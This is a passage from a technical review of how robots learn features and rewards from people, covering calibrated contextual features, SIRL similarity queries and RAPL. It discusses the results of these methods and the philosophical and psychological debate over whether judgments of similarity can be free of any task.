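Traces can include some of this context. Ngui and colleagues extended the trace method to a robot that has to keep an open cup away from a laptop but can carry a closed one anywhere. They gave the robot ordinary traces for the open cup and as many "no preference" traces for the closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The original trace method had no input for the state of the cup, so it learned the same feature for both. Two networks that represented the scene as a graph of linked objects learned almost exactly the right values for the closed cup,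 though in other tests they marked too wide an area around the laptop as bad. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a study with other people.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) focus on context. In their example, a kitchen robot can reach across a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. Many methods would treat these as two tasks with two reward functions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the person's preference for safety over efficiency is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters, which they call the feature's saliency. In their view, context affects saliency in the same way whatever the person prefers, so distance from a cold stove is irrelevant whether someone generally puts safety or efficiency first.

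They therefore pass each ordinary feature, which they call a base feature, through a small network before it reaches the reward. The network takes the base feature φᵢ(s) and the whole state s and returns a calibrated feature φᵢ′(s) between 0 and 1. No one specifies which parts of the state are the relevant context. The output is a reshaped value of the feature, so the program does not need to estimate the feature's importance separately.

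The function that the researchers used to simulate a person shows what such a network has to learn. With d for distance from the stove and h for heat, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the calibrated feature is 1 when the stove is off. Otherwise it is

φ′ = (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A higher value means that the robot respects the feature better:

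| Distance from the stove | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward gives this feature a weight of 2 at every heat setting, moving from a distance of 0.5 to 0.8 adds nothing to the reward when the stove is off and 1.48 at half heat. A person who cares less about the stove would have a smaller weight on the same calibrated feature.

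### Contextual feature queries

To train the network, the program shows a person two states and asks which one has the robot better respecting a named feature, given the context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call this a contextual feature query. If the feature is distance from the laptop, the person might choose a state with an empty mug over one in which a full mug is dangerously close. The question is only about that feature, so the answer should not depend on how the person would weigh it against anything else.

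The label y is 1 if the first state respects the feature better, 0 if the second does, and 0.5 if the two are equal. The "equal" answer lets people say that a difference doesn't matter. For example, when the stove is off in both states, the person can mark them as equal even if the robot's positions are far apart. If people had to choose one of the states, they would pick at random, and the network would need many such answers to learn that the two values are the same.

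For any set of answers D, the loss is

ℓ(D) = − Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first state wins, calculated from the two values of φ′. When y is 0.5, the loss is smallest at P = 0.5, which means equal values, as with the starts and ends of traces. The program calculates ℓ separately for the "equal" answers and the others, and combines them as

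L = [ λ ℓ(D_equal) + ℓ(D_different) ] / |D|

with λ set to 10 in the experiments. Once the calibrated features are ready, the program freezes them and learns their weights from ordinary preference queries.

Each calibrated feature has its own network and data. A person can skip the queries for any feature that doesn't depend on context and add a feature later without retraining the others. Training also doesn't require a population of reward functions.

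### Results in simulation

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built three simulated settings in which a robot arm carried a block of variable weight, a cup of variable fullness or a utensil of variable sharpness near a stove of variable heat. Each setting had three features, such as height above the table and distance from the stove and the laptop, and each state consisted of 23 numbers. They trained representations with simulated answers, then used these to learn ten held-out rewards. Each reward was a weighted sum of the three true calibrated features, with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

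The baselines were multi-task networks with 10, 25 or 50 training preferences, plus a network trained on a single preference that weighted all three features equally. In one experiment context affected only one feature, and every method had 100 pretraining queries. In the other it affected all three, and every method had 300, which the calibrated method split evenly between its three networks. The table shows how often the learned rewards agreed with the true ones on unseen pairs of states:

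| Setting | Features that depend on context | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup | all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
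| Utensil | all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The queries in the table are the preference queries for each new reward. The largest gain, 14.9 percentage points, came with five queries in the block setting. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the baselines needed ten times as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. This difference is in the queries for each new reward, since all the methods used the same number in pretraining.

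The single-feature experiment gave the calibrated method a considerable advantage. The researchers specified which feature depended on context and left the other two, which were already correct, unchanged. All 100 queries could then go to the one network that needed training. When all three features depended on context, this advantage disappeared and the gain with five queries fell to between 3.9 and 9.3 points. The calibrated method still started from the correct base features, and the true rewards were weighted sums of exactly the quantities it was trained to learn.

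The baselines also had to split very few labels among their training preferences. With 100 queries and 50 preferences, each preference got two. In most of the single-feature tests, the strongest baselines were the networks trained on ten preferences and on one. The results do not show how the methods would compare with far more labels.

### What people taught

In a study with 12 people aged 22 to 65, participants taught two relationships: how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the robot's distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. They first practised with 50 queries and then answered 100 for each feature. The researchers expected each set of 100 to take eight to ten minutes. Participants then inspected four versions of each feature without knowing which was which. One was the base feature, and the others came from the first 25, the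 first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated how well each version matched their own preference on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4):

| Contextual feature queries | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Every calibrated version received significantly higher ratings than the base feature, and 50 queries led to significantly higher ratings than 25. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries, and for the stove the average rating was the same at both.

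Participants judged the features by looking at points around the robot, coloured by the feature's value at each position. They never saw a robot act on a reward built from the features they had taught. Their ratings show that they could answer the queries and recognised their own preferences in the result, but are only indirect evidence that a robot would behave as they wanted.

Before answering, each participant wrote a sentence or two about their preference. For the utensil, six of the 12 gave the same general rule that sharper things should stay further away. The other six described five variations. Two of these participants considered spoons and spatulas equally sharp, and another wanted a zone around the person that no utensil should enter. For the stove, seven gave the rule that more heat requires more distance, and five had their own variations. One wanted the robot to stay half a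 countertop away whenever the stove was on. Another wanted it to keep clear of the stove and did not mention heat.

About half the participants therefore held an individual variant of the common preference. This number is rough because one reviewer sorted the descriptions. People who wrote only the general rule may also have had exceptions in mind. The experimenters had suggested a general preference beforehand, which may have made the answers more alike.

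This variety makes it harder to separate context from preference as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose. They assumed that distance from a stove doesn't matter when the stove is cold, but one participant taught the robot to stay away from the space above it even when it was off. A calibrated feature may still serve many later rewards for one person, but someone else in the household may need a different feature. The researchers think common preferences could be a starting point, with some further teaching for each person.

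One participant wanted the robot's hand to stay further from a hotter stove, except when the hand was holding a spatula. The network could represent this exception because it receives the whole state. But if the spatula matters because the robot is cooking, the exception comes from a task, and the person's answers would bring that task into a representation that is supposed to be task-independent. Each participant answered questions about a feature only once, so the study can't show whether they would give the same answers with another task in mind.

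### What the person has to provide

Both methods work only if people can name a feature and think about it separately from everything else. This is easy for distance from a laptop, but Bobu and colleagues say people may not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort, even if they know they want it. They also expect traces to be awkward for hard limits, where a feature's value jumps instead of falling gradually.

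*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* reduces this work for the user. The person intervenes when the robot makes a mistake, and the robot then learns a feature that describes the failure and uses it to adjust its behaviour. This means the robot still has to fail before it can learn the feature. In an experiment with 48 participants on household tasks, features added this way improved the robot's performance and measures of workload and usability.

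The effort also grows with the number of features. At the speed the researchers expected, teaching ten context-dependent features with 50 queries each would take 40 to 50 minutes, and twice that with 100 queries each. If the person has to teach the base features as well, ten traces for each of ten base features would add 100 traces. They would do this only once, and each new reward might then need only five or ten preference queries. The effort may never be worthwhile for a robot that will do only one or two tasks, particularly if several people in the house need their own versions.

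Calibrated features also need existing base features that people can understand. In the experiments, the researchers wrote these as exact formulas. Traces could supply them instead, but the results with novices suggest that errors might build up, and the study did not test the two methods together. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention language models as another source, citing *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025).

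Randomly chosen queries also waste some of the person's time. In the simulations, the stove's heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any random state had the stove exactly off, the point at which the simulated person abruptly stopped caring about distance. The learned features failed to show that distance was irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty. For a full cup, they gave low values almost everywhere and missed the high values at the edge of the robot's reach. The user study avoided these failures by using a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness, so the important cases came up often.

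For traces, Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same data and asking for new traces from states where the networks disagree. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose actively selecting contextual queries in a similar way, or using trace-like input to collect many comparisons within one important context. Disagreement would not always reveal a gap in the training data, though. If no training state has the stove off, all the networks may give the same wrong answer for states where it is off.

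## Asking which behaviours are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) for features that people use but cannot name, and so cannot teach one at a time. The robot shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most alike, and the person doesn't have to say why. If they pick two that pass on opposite sides of the table but are both low and far from the laptop, the side of the table probably doesn't matter to them. If they treat two trajectories as different even though the arm moves almost identically, something in the small difference probably matters. A network trained on several hundred such answers learns all the features at once.

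Bobu and colleagues say that SIRL meets both conditions for a task-agnostic method. They assume no knowledge of the task distribution, and they "do not require access to a population of different reward functions during training". The second claim is easy to check because a similarity answer contains no reward. The first depends on what respondents have in mind when they answer and what the experimenters have told them.

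### From an answer to a loss

A person can pick the two most similar of three trajectories without deciding how similar two trajectories must be to count as alike. If the robot instead asks whether two trajectories are alike, each person needs such a threshold. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* that thresholds differ between people, so their answers often conflict.

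Write P₁ and P₂ for the two trajectories that the person picks and N for the odd one out. SIRL measures how far apart two trajectories are by the squared distance between their embeddings:

d(ξ, ξ′) = ‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖²

Training uses a triplet loss, which researchers had already used widely to model how people perceive objects. It takes an anchor A, a positive example P that should be close to the anchor, and a negative example N that should be further away:

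L_trip(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once the negative example is further from the anchor than the positive one by at least the margin α. Many similarity questions have a fixed anchor, as in "Is B or C more like A?" SIRL's question has none. Someone who picks P₁ and P₂ implies that P₁ is closer to P₂ than to N, and also that P₂ is closer to P₁ than to N. The full loss therefore uses each of the two as the anchor in turn:

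L_sim(φ) = Σ [ L_trip(P₁, P₂, N) + L_trip(P₂, P₁, N) ]

For example, let φ return two numbers and let the margin be 0.5. The person picks two trajectories whose current embeddings are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8), and the odd one out is at (0.9, 0.7). The squared distance between the chosen pair is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The first of them is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 from the odd one, and the second is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37 from it. The two terms of the loss are

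max(0.02 − 0.53 + 0.5, 0) = 0
max(0.02 − 0.37 + 0.5, 0) = 0.15

The embeddings already agree with the person's answer, but the second trajectory is not far enough from the odd one out. If the program could move the embeddings directly, one gradient step of size 0.05 would take them to (0.21, 0.89), (0.23, 0.82) and (0.96, 0.69), and both terms would then be zero. The program changes the network's weights instead, so an answer about three trajectories can also move the embeddings of thousands of others.

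The margin prevents a useless solution in which the network gives every trajectory the same embedding. Without a margin, this solution would have a loss of zero because every distance would be zero. With a margin of 0.5, it has a loss of 1 on every query.

### A frozen representation and a new head

After this training, the program freezes φ and fits a new reward head to each person's preference answers. In the robot arm experiments, the head received six numbers instead of 2,037, but with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, it still had about a million weights.

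Bobu and colleagues also tried training φ along with the head on the preference queries. SIRL did better with φ frozen, while every other representation they tested did better unfrozen. A plausible reason is that a few dozen preference answers bring back the spurious correlations when they can alter the whole network, and that only SIRL's representation was good enough for this harm to outweigh the benefit of further training. But if φ is frozen, later preference queries can't restore a feature that the similarity answers left out.

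### Distances do not name the features

The loss depends on φ only through distances, so any two representations with the same distances have the same loss. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) gives the general form of what comparisons of distances leave undetermined:

f(x) = λR(x) + b

Here λ is a positive number that multiplies every distance, R is a rotation or reflection (not a reward head), and b shifts every point equally. None of these changes which of two distances is larger.

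Suppose that a person judges similarity by height above the table, h, and distance from the laptop, l, and gives both equal importance. A representation that returns h and l agrees with all their answers. So does the same representation turned by 45 degrees, which returns

z₁ = (h + l)/√2 and z₂ = (h − l)/√2

This does not harm reward learning. On the day the favourite mug was full, the owner's reward was −2h + 4l. In the new coordinates it is 1.41z₁ − 4.24z₂, and a head can learn these weights as well as the original ones. But neither is the weight on the laptop, so the robot cannot tell its owner how much the laptop counts in the learned reward, and an engineer cannot inspect or correct that feature separately. When people teach features by traces instead, each number in the representation keeps the name its teacher gave it.

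Feature prediction error does not reveal the difference, because the linear regression undoes any rotation before the error is measured. A low error means that the features can be predicted from linear combinations of the representation's dimensions.

Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that comparisons determine the points even to this extent only when there are very many points. With a limited number of trajectories, the embeddings can usually move slightly without changing any answer. Coda and Arias-Castro prove a similar result for points on a sphere. Restricting the embeddings to a sphere prevents stretching and shifting, but the points can still rotate.

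Other restrictions can fix the axes. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, asked people which of three photographed objects was the odd one out. They fitted an embedding to the answers, requiring its numbers to be positive and sparse, meaning mostly close to zero. Rotating such an embedding generally makes some numbers negative or fills in the zeros, so one set of axes fits better than the others. The resulting 66 dimensions were interpretable, with one about desserts and another about plants. SIRL has no such restriction. Sparsity might not suit robot motion anyway, because quantities such as height and distance from a laptop are rarely close to zero.

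### Tests with simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL in two simulated settings where they knew the true features. The simpler was a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory visits nine cells between opposite corners and ends at one of seven angles, which gives 19 inputs (nine pairs of coordinates and the angle). The four true features were the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle. If every move goes to a neighbouring cell, there are only 70 routes from a given corner to the opposite one, and the seven angles bring the total to 490 trajectories.

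The other setting was the robot arm with 2,037 inputs. To create varied motions, a program drew 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, computed the shortest path for each, and bent the path at up to three random points. The true features were height above the table, how upright the gripper was, horizontal distance from a laptop, and horizontal distance from a person, with positions in front of the person counted as closer than those at their side.

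A simulated person answered all the queries. For a similarity query, the program computed the four true features of each trajectory and picked the two trajectories with the closest values. For a preference query, it picked the trajectory with the higher reward. Every reward was a weighted sum of the same four features. SIRL received only the raw trajectories and the answers.

Every method that learned from people received the same number of answers, N, which ranged from 100 to 1,000. The multi-task baselines had to divide theirs among several reward functions:

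| Representation | Learned from | Answers per reward function, N = 100 | Answers per reward function, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | similarity answers | none | none |
| One preference | an ideal user who weighs all features equally | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 preferences | 10 simulated users | 10 | 100 |
| 50 preferences | 50 simulated users | 2 | 20 |
| VAE | trajectories without labels | none | none |
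| Random network | nothing | none | none |

The VAE, or variational autoencoder, is a network that learns to compress a trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The researchers also tested a version of SIRL that trained this way before using any similarity answers.

In the grid, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error than every baseline. Among the networks trained on preferences, the one with ten users did best, and the one with 50 did worse than the random network. SIRL avoids spreading its labels thinly across users because its answers aren't tied to any reward function. For the arm, SIRL also had the lowest error once it had enough answers.

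The researchers then tested the representations on 20 random reward functions. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted unseen preferences better than all the baselines in both settings. In the grid, methods performed about as well with 100 pretraining answers as with 500 or 1,000, which is not surprising with so few possible trajectories.

For the arm, the number of answers mattered a great deal. With 100 similarity answers, rewards built on the frozen SIRL representation performed at chance. The networks trained on 100 preference answers did about as well as the random network, but unlike SIRL, they could still improve while the head was being trained. Someone who can collect only 100 similarity answers for a robot like this would do better to start with preference queries instead.

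Starting SIRL with VAE training helped in this case, but accuracy rose no higher than that of the VAE alone. With 1,000 answers, starting with VAE training improved the results in the grid but worsened them for the arm, where the VAE alone did very badly.

The random network was a strong baseline, and only its initial weights were random. The reported scores for all the baselines come from unfrozen networks, so it learned every reward from scratch, without pretraining. This often worked better than pretraining on preferences. A random network also did well in one of Dennler and colleagues' tests, which involved predicting how people would rank a robot's head movements. It tied for the highest accuracy with two methods that had learned from human data. They note that a random network cannot pick up spurious correlations.

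Giving each method the same number of answers slightly favours SIRL, because a choice among three options can convey up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. Each SIRL answer also requires a person to watch three trajectories instead of two. A stricter comparison would have given the preference baselines about 1,600 answers for SIRL's 1,000. That would still be a small data set for multi-task pretraining, for which Hejna and Sadigh used 1.5 million labels. The simulations show that SIRL makes better use of a small number of answers, but they give little evidence about what happens when labels are plentiful.

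### Where the simulated person helps

The simulated person judged similarity by the same four features that the researchers used to build the test rewards, so each answer reflected everything a test reward could depend on and nothing else. The preference baselines also learned from rewards made of these four features, so the overlap alone doesn't explain why SIRL beat them. SIRL's advantage is that a similarity answer involves all four features, while one person's preferences may give some features hardly any weight.

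The overlap does limit what we can conclude about unknown tasks. The results show that a triplet loss can recover features from consistent answers about raw trajectories, which was far from certain with 2,037 inputs and 1,000 answers, but they cannot show that real people's sense of similarity includes the features they will care about later.

Suppose one test reward had depended on a fifth feature, such as speed. The simulated person would have called a fast and a slow trajectory alike whenever the other four features matched, and the triplet loss would have trained the network to ignore speed. A network trained from scratch could still have learned about speed from the preference queries, so for this reward SIRL might well have done worse than no pretraining.

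Similarity queries also don't help when two aspects always occur together in the trajectories. In the toy box example, people who judge by size give the same answers as people who judge by colour, so a network could learn either.

### Ten people and two features

Bobu and colleagues then ran a study with ten people from their campus, aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. The simulated scene contained the arm, a table and a laptop but no person, which left two features. Participants could rotate the view, replay each trajectory and see its path drawn in the scene.

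The experimenters explained the two features and gave examples of preferences about them, but did not yet assign any preference. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. They then received a scenario with a specific preference. In one scenario, there was smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug was also empty, so the robot should stay close to the laptop as well. Each participant then answered 100 preference queries for their own scenario.

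The researchers trained one shared representation on all 1,000 similarity answers. Its feature prediction error was about half that of a random network (p < .0001). They then trained a reward for each participant on 70 of that person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with 50 different splits. To see how well the method would work for someone new, they also trained a representation on nine participants' similarity answers and tested it with the tenth person's preferences. In a third test, they replaced the real preference answers with simulated ones for ten rewards. SIRL was significantly more accurate than the random network each time:

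| Similarity answers from | Preference answers from | F(1,18) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten participants | the same participants | 6.02 | .025 |
| the other nine participants | the held-out participant | 4.75 | .043 |
| all ten participants | simulated users | 16.11 | < .001 |

The gain in accuracy was much smaller than in the simulations. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the interface, since three-dimensional motion is hard to judge on a flat screen. Some participants changed their minds about which trajectories were alike after rotating the view. Some also struggled to choose when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. Response times varied between queries, and the researchers suggest giving slow answers less weight.

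Held-out participants did almost as well as those who had contributed similarity answers. This is the most encouraging result for reusing a representation with new people, but the evidence is weak. Adjusting the significance threshold for three tests lowers it to about .017, and only the result with simulated preferences passes. The analysis also treated the scores for SIRL and the random network as if they came from separate groups, although the same ten people supplied both. A paired test might have been more sensitive. In the held-out test, any two of the ten representations shared eight of their nine contributors, so the ten results were not independent.

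SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose preferences involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the representation had mixed the two. A head has to separate them for someone who cares only about height, and 70 noisy answers may be too few to do this well.

The study compared SIRL only with a random network, which had been the best realistic baseline in the simulations. It therefore shows that people's similarity answers contain useful information, but not that asking for them is the best use of people's time. The random network had 1,000 fewer answers to learn from. Each participant could have spent the first phase answering 100 more preference queries, so that their own reward was trained on 170 answers instead of 70. The study could also have compared SIRL with multi-task pretraining without collecting new data, by using nine participants' preference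 answers to pretrain a representation for the tenth.

The experimenters had also told participants which two features to consider, and then assigned them preferences about those features. The human study therefore repeats the overlap from the simulations, in a weaker form. Bobu and colleagues say that they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' internal representation, and propose a less structured study with people who already know their robot. Dennler and colleagues chose robot signals for their own experiments partly because people have varied preferences about them without being told what to prefer. They also object that answering similarity queries is a separate chore, which someone who wants to customise a robot may have little motivation to do first.

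### Collecting answers from many people

Because similarity answers contain no preferences, Bobu and colleagues suggest splitting the work of answering among many people and sharing the resulting representation. Ten people giving 100 answers each can supply as many as the largest data set in the simulations.

*Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) proved that learning a representation of n items with d numbers each requires roughly the smaller of nd and n² labelled comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 trajectories and six numbers each, this would take on the order of 60,000 answers, far more than the 1,000 in the SIRL experiments. The bound covers arbitrary embeddings, in which one item's position need not reveal anything about another's. SIRL can use fewer answers because its network computes the embedding from the trajectory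 itself, so trajectories with similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings. This saving is smaller when small differences in the input matter to people.

The largest collections of similarity judgments are about photographs of objects. Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people for 1,854 kinds of objects. A complete set would have required more than a billion. An earlier model trained on 1.46 million judgments had 49 dimensions, while the model trained on the full data set had 66, some of which split up broader ones. Yet accuracy on new triplets was no higher with the larger data set (64.1%) than with the smaller one (64.6%). In reward learning, accuracy on similarity queries can therefore level off while the representation still lacks features that a later preference might need.

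People also disagree about similarity. As part of the same project, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that each person's answer matched the majority answer of the other 29 67.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When Hebart and colleagues showed people the same triplet twice, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some participants may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap between 67.8% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. Nobody has published comparable figures for robot trajectories, which may be harder to compare than photographs of everyday objects.

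Lu and colleagues explain how such differences arise. In one of their examples, a worker sees three photographs of dogs. Two of the dogs have the same colour, and a different pair has the same face shape. The worker could reasonably call either pair more alike, and may go by colour in one triplet and by shape in the next. Similarly, robot trajectories A and B might be equally high above the table while B and C are equally far from the laptop. If half the participants pair A with B and the other half pair B with C, no single set of distances can match everyone's answers. A network trained on the pooled answers learns a compromise between them, as if the disagreement were noise.

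Their solution is a network with shared lower layers and several branches, called views, which each produce their own embedding. To predict a worker's answer, the program averages the similarities from all the views, giving more weight to views in which one pair is clearly the closest and to views this worker tends to use. It learns both the workers' tendencies and the rest of the network from the workers' answers. Lu and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where the two attributes were known, and on photographs of dogs. They report that each view came to represent an independent attribute.

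A robot version would preserve the two conditions as well as SIRL does, because workers still wouldn't express preferences about behaviour. It could also reduce the problem of unnamed axes, since a view about height would be separate from one about the laptop. But the designer would have to choose the number of views, and each worker would have to answer enough queries to reveal which views they use.

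### When similarity means similar reward

SIRL's experiments used exact positions and orientations from a simulator. A robot in a real kitchen has camera images, and its network would also have to learn to find the laptop in them. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work, including SIRL, for this restriction to simple inputs. Their method, RAPL, uses triplets to adapt a vision network already trained on large image collections.

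RAPL asks a different question. A person ranks three videos by preference. If they prefer video i to j and j to k, the program records that j is more like i than k is. It then trains the network to make this answer probable:

P(j is more like i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))]

The distance d between two videos comes from optimal transport, which here matches the frames of one video to those of the other. The reward for a new video depends on how closely it matches the person's preferred behaviour in the adapted representation.

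Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a physical robot arm that picked up bags of chips without crushing them, picked up cups, and placed forks in a bowl. They used 20 human rankings to adapt the network, then used the learned reward to generate many more rankings to train the robot. This took a fifth as much human preference data as the usual approach. The reduction matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day in their experiments.

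But these triplets do not lead to a task-agnostic representation. Suppose φ returned only the reward. Whenever a person prefers i to j and j to k, j's reward is closer to i's than k's is, so this φ would agree with every ranking. It could still be useless for the next task. On the day of the full favourite mug, a trajectory at a height of 0.1 metres and a laptop distance of 0.5 has the same reward, 1.8, as one at a height of 0.3 and a distance of 0.6. RAPL's answers do not train the network to distinguish the two, even though their rewards on the day of the steaming meal are 1.0 and 2.1.

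The training method is much the same as SIRL's, but the person answers with one task in mind, and the representation needs to keep only what matters for that task. SIRL avoids this dependence on one task only if people can judge how alike two behaviours are without thinking of a particular task.

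## Can a judgment of similarity be free of a task?

When a robot asks a person which two of three trajectories are most alike, it doesn't say in what respect. The person has to decide, and may do so by thinking about what the robot is for. Someone worried about their laptop will probably group trajectories by how far they stay from it. If people always judge similarity with some purpose in mind, each answer builds a task into the representation, even though the robot didn't specify one.

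### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the classic case for this objection in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argues that if two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything else, because any two things share some property. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar.

Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things. If the only things in the universe are three trajectories, X, Y and Z, then X and Y share two properties, because both belong to the class {X, Y} and to the class {X, Y, Z}. Each of the other two pairs also shares two. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, which is 256 for ten trajectories, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other.

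The count in this argument includes classes that nobody would ever notice, and an obvious reply is to count only important properties. Goodman answers that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, colour and material of the luggage. The pilot cares mostly about its weight, and the passengers care about where it is going and whose it is, so each could sort the same suitcases differently.

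Goodman also compares similarity to motion. Calling two things similar is incomplete without saying in what respect, just as saying that something is moving is incomplete without a frame of reference. But once someone names the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two trajectories are similar in staying far from the laptop means only that both stay far from the laptop.

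The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, built this dependence into a formula for how people judge similarity, which he called the contrast model:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features that a person considers for the objects a and b. A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out to the person, and θ, α and β determine how much the shared and unshared features count.

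Both f and the feature sets can change with the situation. Tversky thinks people know a great deal about any object and pick a short list of features relevant to the task. For example, when someone asks how similar two countries are politically, all nonpolitical features get a weight of zero.

Suppose that trajectory X is low and far from the laptop, Y is low and near it, and Z is high and far from it. Let θ be 1 and let α and β be ½. If height stands out more, with a value of 3 compared with 1 for laptop distance, the similarity of X and Y is 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. The similarity of X and Z is 1 − 1½ − 1½ = −2, and that of Y and Z is −4, so the person picks X and Y as the most similar pair. If the two values are swapped, the same person looking at the same three trajectories picks X and Z.

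### How much does context change the answer?

The formula allows context to matter but can't show how much it does. In Tversky's best-known experiment on this, people chose the country most similar to Austria. One group of 35 had Sweden, Hungary and Poland as options, and for the other group Norway replaced Poland:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
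| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that a feature stands out more when it helps to sort the objects in the set. When other participants divided the four countries into groups, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the fourth country was Poland, and 96% put Austria with Hungary if the fourth was Norway. The similarity judgments shifted in the same direction. Over 20 pairs of such sets, they shifted by an average of 9 percentage points.

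SIRL would have a serious problem if the third trajectory in a query changed how alike the other two seem. People's answers would then not reflect the single fixed set of distances that the triplet loss is meant to learn.

But a simpler explanation for the percentages is that Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary. If we add the neighbours together, the Nordic share is 49% in the first group and 40% in the second. This difference of 9 points, compared with 35 for Sweden alone, could easily be chance with 35 people in each group.

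*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested this explanation in four preregistered studies with Dutch students and American online workers. Two studies used countries and two used drawings of faces. When participants chose one option, as in the original, the effect was much smaller (d = 0.23, in standard deviations). Participants also ranked all three options, which stops similar options from splitting the vote. The overall effect in the rankings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25, though one of the face studies still found a clear shift of 17.5 points. The third option therefore seems to matter much less than Tversky's figures suggest, which is reassuring for SIRL.

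Other findings are harder to dismiss. Tversky asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries. Ratings were higher on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. He argued that being European counts for little when every country on the list is European. The result was only just statistically significant, but a similar effect could easily arise when people compare robot trajectories. If every trajectory in the training set keeps the cup upright, people have no reason to consider whether it is upright.

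The wording of the question can matter too. SIRL treats picking the two most similar trajectories as equivalent to picking the most dissimilar one. In Tversky's experiments, people gave more weight to shared features when they judged similarity than when they judged difference. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, yet 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. SIRL's two wordings may therefore not be interchangeable, though the result may not carry over because Tversky's participants compared two pairs instead of looking for an odd one out.

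An experiment described in *Similarity in Context* also provides evidence against representing similarity as a fixed set of distances. People reliably judged a target to be more like A than B, more like B than C, and more like C than A. No fixed set of distances can match all three judgments, because A would have to be both closer to the target than C and farther from it.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is useful as an explanation only if we can specify the respects in which things are similar. They argue that the process of comparing two things helps determine those respects, and they reject restricting similarity to hard-wired perception as a way to save it. On this view, the trajectories being compared limit which answers make sense, even for someone with no task in mind. This weakens Goodman's objection, since people don't choose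 respects arbitrarily. Their answers can still be inconsistent, because a different comparison can bring out different respects, as the cycles suggest.

### Tasks in the labeller's head

Bobu and colleagues write that similarity queries "implicitly capture the distribution of tasks in the human's head", so they do not claim that people judge similarity without any purpose. They consider this an advantage, because a person can draw on everything they expect a robot to do. They also acknowledge that the answers may not be entirely independent of preferences, because some participants struggled to trade off height against laptop distance.

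A simple model shows what it would mean for a person to carry a task distribution. Suppose that the weight of feature i in someone's similarity judgments is its average importance over their tasks:

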